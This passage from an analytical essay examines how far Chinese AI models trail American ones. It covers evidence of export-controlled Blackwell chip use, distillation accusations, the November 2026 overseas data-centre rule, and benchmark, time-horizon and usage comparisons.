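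Several Chinese companies seem to have used Blackwell anyway. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reports a test by Will DePue, whom PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026) identifies as a former OpenAI employee. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers, which a chip generates from a starting value called a seed. The pattern of those numbers depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has, and traces of it survive training. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for matches to the published models.

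The two versions of DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026, matched Blackwell chips, as did Kimi K3, by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and recent models from MiniMax and Ant Group. DeepSeek-V3 matched the older generation, as the company's own account implies, but the test cannot distinguish an H800 from an H100, so it does not resolve the dispute over banned chips. The matches are very unlikely to be accidents. Sigma measures how far a result stands out from random variation. In a search of that size, the best chance match should reach about 8 sigma, while the strongest evidence for each of the six Blackwell models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

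The test identifies the chip that created a model's starting numbers. A developer could create them on Blackwell and then train on another chip, but that would be odd. The test does not show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. A Chinese company could rent Blackwell chips in a foreign data centre, though the legality of that was disputed. In July 2026 US officials said that Moonshot had both bought Blackwell systems and rented time abroad (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House's account (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*).

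These results weaken the claim that Chinese AI has found a path independent of American hardware. State media presented DeepSeek as proof that China could do without the best American chips, but the company appears to have switched to better ones when it could get them. DePue estimates that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months. The newest models he could analyse from Alibaba, Tencent and Z.ai matched Nvidia's older generation of chips. The delivery company Meituan is an exception. It says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on another kind of specialised AI chip, and DePue found no trace of Nvidia hardware in the model.

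### Distillation

A Chinese model can also depend on American ones through its training data. On 29 January 2025 OpenAI told The New York Times that it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". OpenAI's terms of service forbid such distillation. The best-known public evidence was that early DeepSeek models often answered "I'm ChatGPT" when asked what they were. CSIS considers this evidence quite strong, but it is weaker than it looks because V3's web data contained AI-generated text, and a model can pick up the phrase from such text.

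The accusations became more specific in February 2026. OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that people linked to DeepSeek had worked around its access restrictions. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses and other account data. Anthropic published totals and described its methods but did not release the logs, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. In July a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3.

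Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek. Even at 2,000 tokens each, that would be 300 million tokens, or 0.002 per cent of the text that DeepSeek used to train V3. Distillation on that scale could not replace a main training run, but it could still matter in the final stages of training, where developers use far less data and the quality of each example matters more.

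CGTN's reply that distillation is routine and DeepSeek's work innovative is fair but incomplete. American companies often distil their own large models into smaller ones, but the complaint is about taking another company's outputs without permission. The reply also does not support the claim of independence, since a company that learns from American models benefits from the American compute that went into them.

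Better evidence that this matters came in November 2026, and it did not depend on an American company's accusation. Z.ai delayed its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release that month. One person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If so, Z.ai had relied on distillation enough that restricting it helped delay a flagship model. The company did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says matches models about three to four times its size.

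### The rule on overseas data centres

Until November 2026, US rules mainly controlled where chips went, so a Chinese company that could not import certain chips could still rent them in a country such as Malaysia. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, said a rule that took effect on 19 November was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. In effect, the US government conceded that the earlier rules had left a large gap.

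The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents more than a set amount of compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the threshold at a total processing score of 12 million. That is about 760 H100s, or about 330 Blackwell B200s, which score about 36,000 each. DePue's estimate for Kimi K3 is far higher, at 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips. Linked data centres count as one, so a company cannot stay under the limit by splitting a job between them. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipping such chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for companies with US headquarters.

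Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Z.ai's delayed model could slip into 2027 for the same reason. These forecasts come from anonymous sources, and both companies may find other chips or obtain licences. But they suggest that Chinese companies still need the chips and have kept up partly because of gaps in the controls. The forecasts can be checked after the 90 days end in mid-February 2027.

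## How large the gap between US and Chinese AI models is

Max Tegmark told Xinhua that China had caught up. His remark had some support at the time, because R1 scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several well-known tests.

### R1 and o1

| Test | Content | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
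| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science questions | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider Polyglot | Editing code in several programming languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 30.1% | 47.0% |

These results come from *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek tested its own model but took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because it had difficulty using o1 from mainland China, so the test conditions may have differed. R1's lead of 0.6 percentage points on AIME is too small to matter, since the competition has 30 questions and the lead is less than a fifth of one question. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers scored from 56.7 to 80 per cent across 25 runs of the same test. DeepSeek reduced this kind of variation in R1's result by averaging 64 attempts at each question.

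Two models with equal scores on published benchmarks can still differ in overall ability. R1 did best on mathematics and coding, the skills its reinforcement learning focused on, but scored 17 points below OpenAI's o1 on SimpleQA. Test questions can also leak into training data. DeepSeek deleted passages that shared ten-word sequences with the tests, but it acknowledged that this filter misses paraphrases and that older benchmarks may have leaked.

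DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had offered in preview since September 2024 and released in full to developers on 17 December, 34 days before R1. On 20 December, OpenAI also announced a stronger successor, o3. OpenAI released o3-mini eleven days after R1, followed by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and o3 itself on 16 April.

### Percentage gaps and popularity

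In the months after R1's release, the most flattering comparisons for China were rankings of users' preferences and differences in test scores. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in the site's ranking that corrects for the length and formatting of answers. But voters often cannot tell whether a long proof or a large program is correct.

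Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the best US model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent in March (Caixin Global, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence, which sells research to investors, put the gap at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, Bloomberg's estimate was about 3 per cent, which China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called the lowest on record.

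A small percentage gap between two models' scores can mislead, because it depends on the scale. Suppose two models score 1,500 and 1,460 on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. The gap is 2.7 per cent, but by the Elo formula users would prefer the leader's answer about 56 per cent of the time. Adding 1,500 points to every model's score would halve the percentage gap without changing how often users prefer the leader's answer.

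The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. In December the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46 to 47 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). That gap is about 20 per cent, compared with Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 3 per cent two months earlier. New American releases may explain part of the difference. Easy tests also make models' scores more similar, since no model can exceed 100 per cent. For this reason, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using a single set of benchmarks to compare models from different years.

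### The lag in months

Epoch AI, an American nonprofit, measures the gap in months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Since 2023, Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months, with a range from four to 14, and every model at the top of the index has been American. OpenAI has paid Epoch AI to develop a mathematics benchmark, so the group is not entirely independent of the companies it compares.

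R1 scored 139 on this index. On a slightly different version of the index, Epoch AI gives 137 to o1-mini, which was released in September 2024, four months before R1, and 143 to the full o1, which was released five weeks before R1. Leading models that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot released between July and December 2025 scored about 145, still below the 147 that o3 had reached in April. The margins of error overlap, so the ranking of any two of these models is less certain than the general pattern.

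More recent estimates mostly compare open-weight models with closed ones. Because the best open-weight models are mainly Chinese and the best closed ones are American, these figures are a rough guide to the national gap. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. A Mozilla report also put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware.

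The lag could shorten without the gap in ability shrinking by as much, because the leading models had evidently begun to improve faster. Epoch AI's figure of four months corresponded to 8 points on its index. At the leading models' earlier rate of about 14 points a year, 8 points would have taken seven months. A follower could therefore be fewer months behind and still have about as many points to make up.

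### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5 and about eight months behind the leading US models.

CAISI tested models on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). It reported ability on a scale where each extra 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12.5 times higher. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an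 even chance of solving.

The gap varied greatly by subject:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton mathematics competition | 96% | 96% |
| Doctoral-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles, not fully public | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, not public | 78% | 44% |
| Cybersecurity challenges | 71% | 32% |

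On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its technical report, V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which were only two months old. The estimated lag was therefore two months or eight, depending on the tests used.

Chinese developers have grounds to object to CAISI's estimate of the gap. CAISI belongs to the department that runs the export controls, and NIST, its parent agency, describes it as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". Some of its tests are not public, so outsiders cannot inspect them. CAISI also chose to weight the five subjects equally, so cybersecurity, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas, counts for a fifth of the total.

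Still, CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of the company's published scores. Developers cannot easily train a model for a test they have never seen. CAISI also reported that V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks, so it does not seem to have been trying to make the model look bad. A separate index from Epoch AI puts the long-run average gap at seven months, which makes eight months plausible.

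In November 2025 CAISI rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading American ones. In 2026 it tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the British institute. TechInformed reported that K3 failed to gain full control in any of 41 tasks involving flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser, while the strongest comparison models succeeded in 20 on average. The agencies could run only some of their tests on K3, and they switched off safeguards that the American companies keep on for the public. The result is good evidence of a gap in hacking ability, but weaker evidence about K3's overall ability.

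### How long a task can a model complete?

METR, an American nonprofit, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR bases each task's length on how long it takes human experts, then fits a curve to find the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks involve software.

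METR rates AI models by the length of task they can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In its 2025 tests of Chinese models, DeepSeek's R1 reached 27 minutes and OpenAI's o1 reached 39, but the likely ranges, 14 to 51 and 18 to 82 minutes, overlap too much to rank them. The gap with OpenAI's o3 was clearer. DeepSeek's May 2025 update to R1 reached 31 minutes, a third of the 92 minutes that o3 had reached in April. METR judged that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were similar to leading models from late 2024. It may have underrated the Chinese models, because it spent only about a day adapting its software to each, less than it had spent on some others.

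Another weakness is the small number of long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that an earlier version had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most, many of them in areas that AI companies already train for. According to a forum post by louismegatron, METR's next version included no Chinese models. A comparison for late 2026 therefore has to combine METR's rate of progress with an estimate of the Chinese lag from another source.

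Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. As an illustration, if a Chinese model were seven months behind, Epoch AI's average gap for 2023 to 2025, it would be about 1.94 doublings behind (7/3.6). It could then complete tasks only about a quarter as long (2^1.94 ≈ 3.8).

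| Assumed lag | Leader's task length divided by follower's | Follower's task length when the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 | 12.5 hours |
| 7 months | 3.8 | 7 hours |
| 9 months | 5.7 | 4.8 hours |

The gap in capability can widen even if the lag in time stays the same. When the leader can do four-hour tasks and task length doubles about every three and a half months, a follower seven months behind can do tasks of about one hour. Eleven months later, the leader can do 32-hour tasks and the follower about eight-hour ones, so the difference has grown from three hours to 24 with the same seven-month lag. The ratio also grows if progress speeds up. A seven-month lag means a factor of two when task length doubles every seven months, but a factor of four when it doubles every three and a half.

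The calculation is fairly robust to errors in METR's trend. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent, which would put the ratio between about 3.4 and 4.5. The task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that affects both models equally cancels out of the ratio.

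For some users the practical gap is smaller because, as louismegatron observed, they can run a cheap model again if it fails. A model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts, so one that succeeds half the time reaches 75 per cent in two. This works only if the user can recognise the good answer. The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but a model that lacks a necessary skill will keep failing.

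### The best models in late 2026

The strongest public American models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The Chinese company Moonshot introduced a rival, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. According to EconoTimes, Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of a closed American model. Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, took 177 days to match Claude Fable 5. The two figures use different target models, but they are consistent with Chinese companies' broader lead among open-weight models.

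Chinese models have also matched or beaten closed American ones on particular tasks. In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming work in many steps. In July, Kimi K3 overtook Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of building web pages, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) concluded that it had "all but erased" the US lead. Moonshot itself said only that K3's performance approached Fable's, The Straits Times reported in *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, but beat Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

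Public comparisons also leave out unreleased models. In October, according to Retraction Watch, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts generated by an unreleased model. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The best American systems are probably further ahead than they appear in public rankings. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but a pause in American releases can narrow the gap between released models even if the gap between each side's best models stays the same.

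### What Chinese AI leaders expect

People who build Chinese models were often less confident in them than headline writers were. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic through fundamental breakthroughs within three to five years at less than 20 per cent. Tang Jie of Z.ai, who had warned that the gap might be widening, told China Daily in October that China still had to catch up in advanced chips and basic AI design.

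Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, was more optimistic in the same article, saying that DeepSeek had cut China's lag from two or three years to two or three months. Epoch AI's figures don't support either estimate, since the lags it found after 2023 ranged from four to 14 months. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research academy, said Chinese models were broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker at difficult reasoning and using tools. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that chip controls and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

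### Who uses Chinese models

The claim that the US has lost its dominance is strongest when judged by how many people choose Chinese models, particularly open-weight ones. A country can do well on this measure even if its models are less capable. NIST reported in September 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January. That November the Financial Times reported on a study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, which found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17 per cent of downloads of new open models over the previous year, just ahead of American developers at 15.8 per cent. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because one person may download a model repeatedly and never use it, while another may serve millions of people from a single copy.

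Usage figures support a similar conclusion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, in the 30 days to 7 October 2026. It handled about 85 trillion tokens, China Daily reported, and models from Z.ai, Tencent and Xiaomi were also in the top ten. But OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around, often for low prices, and many large customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The DeepSeek model averaged about 2.8 trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter. Figures in Cloutier and colleagues imply that OpenAI's own service for developers was already handling about 20 trillion a day in March, excluding ChatGPT.

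American companies still earn a great deal from closed models. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion. An American company can also host a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers and keep the revenue. Widespread use of Chinese models therefore gives their developers influence, but not necessarily the income or control that American companies get from closed models.

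Much of this adoption came well after the claims of early 2025. Cloutier and colleagues wrote that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. But they thought GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding jobs that had made Anthropic's fortune.
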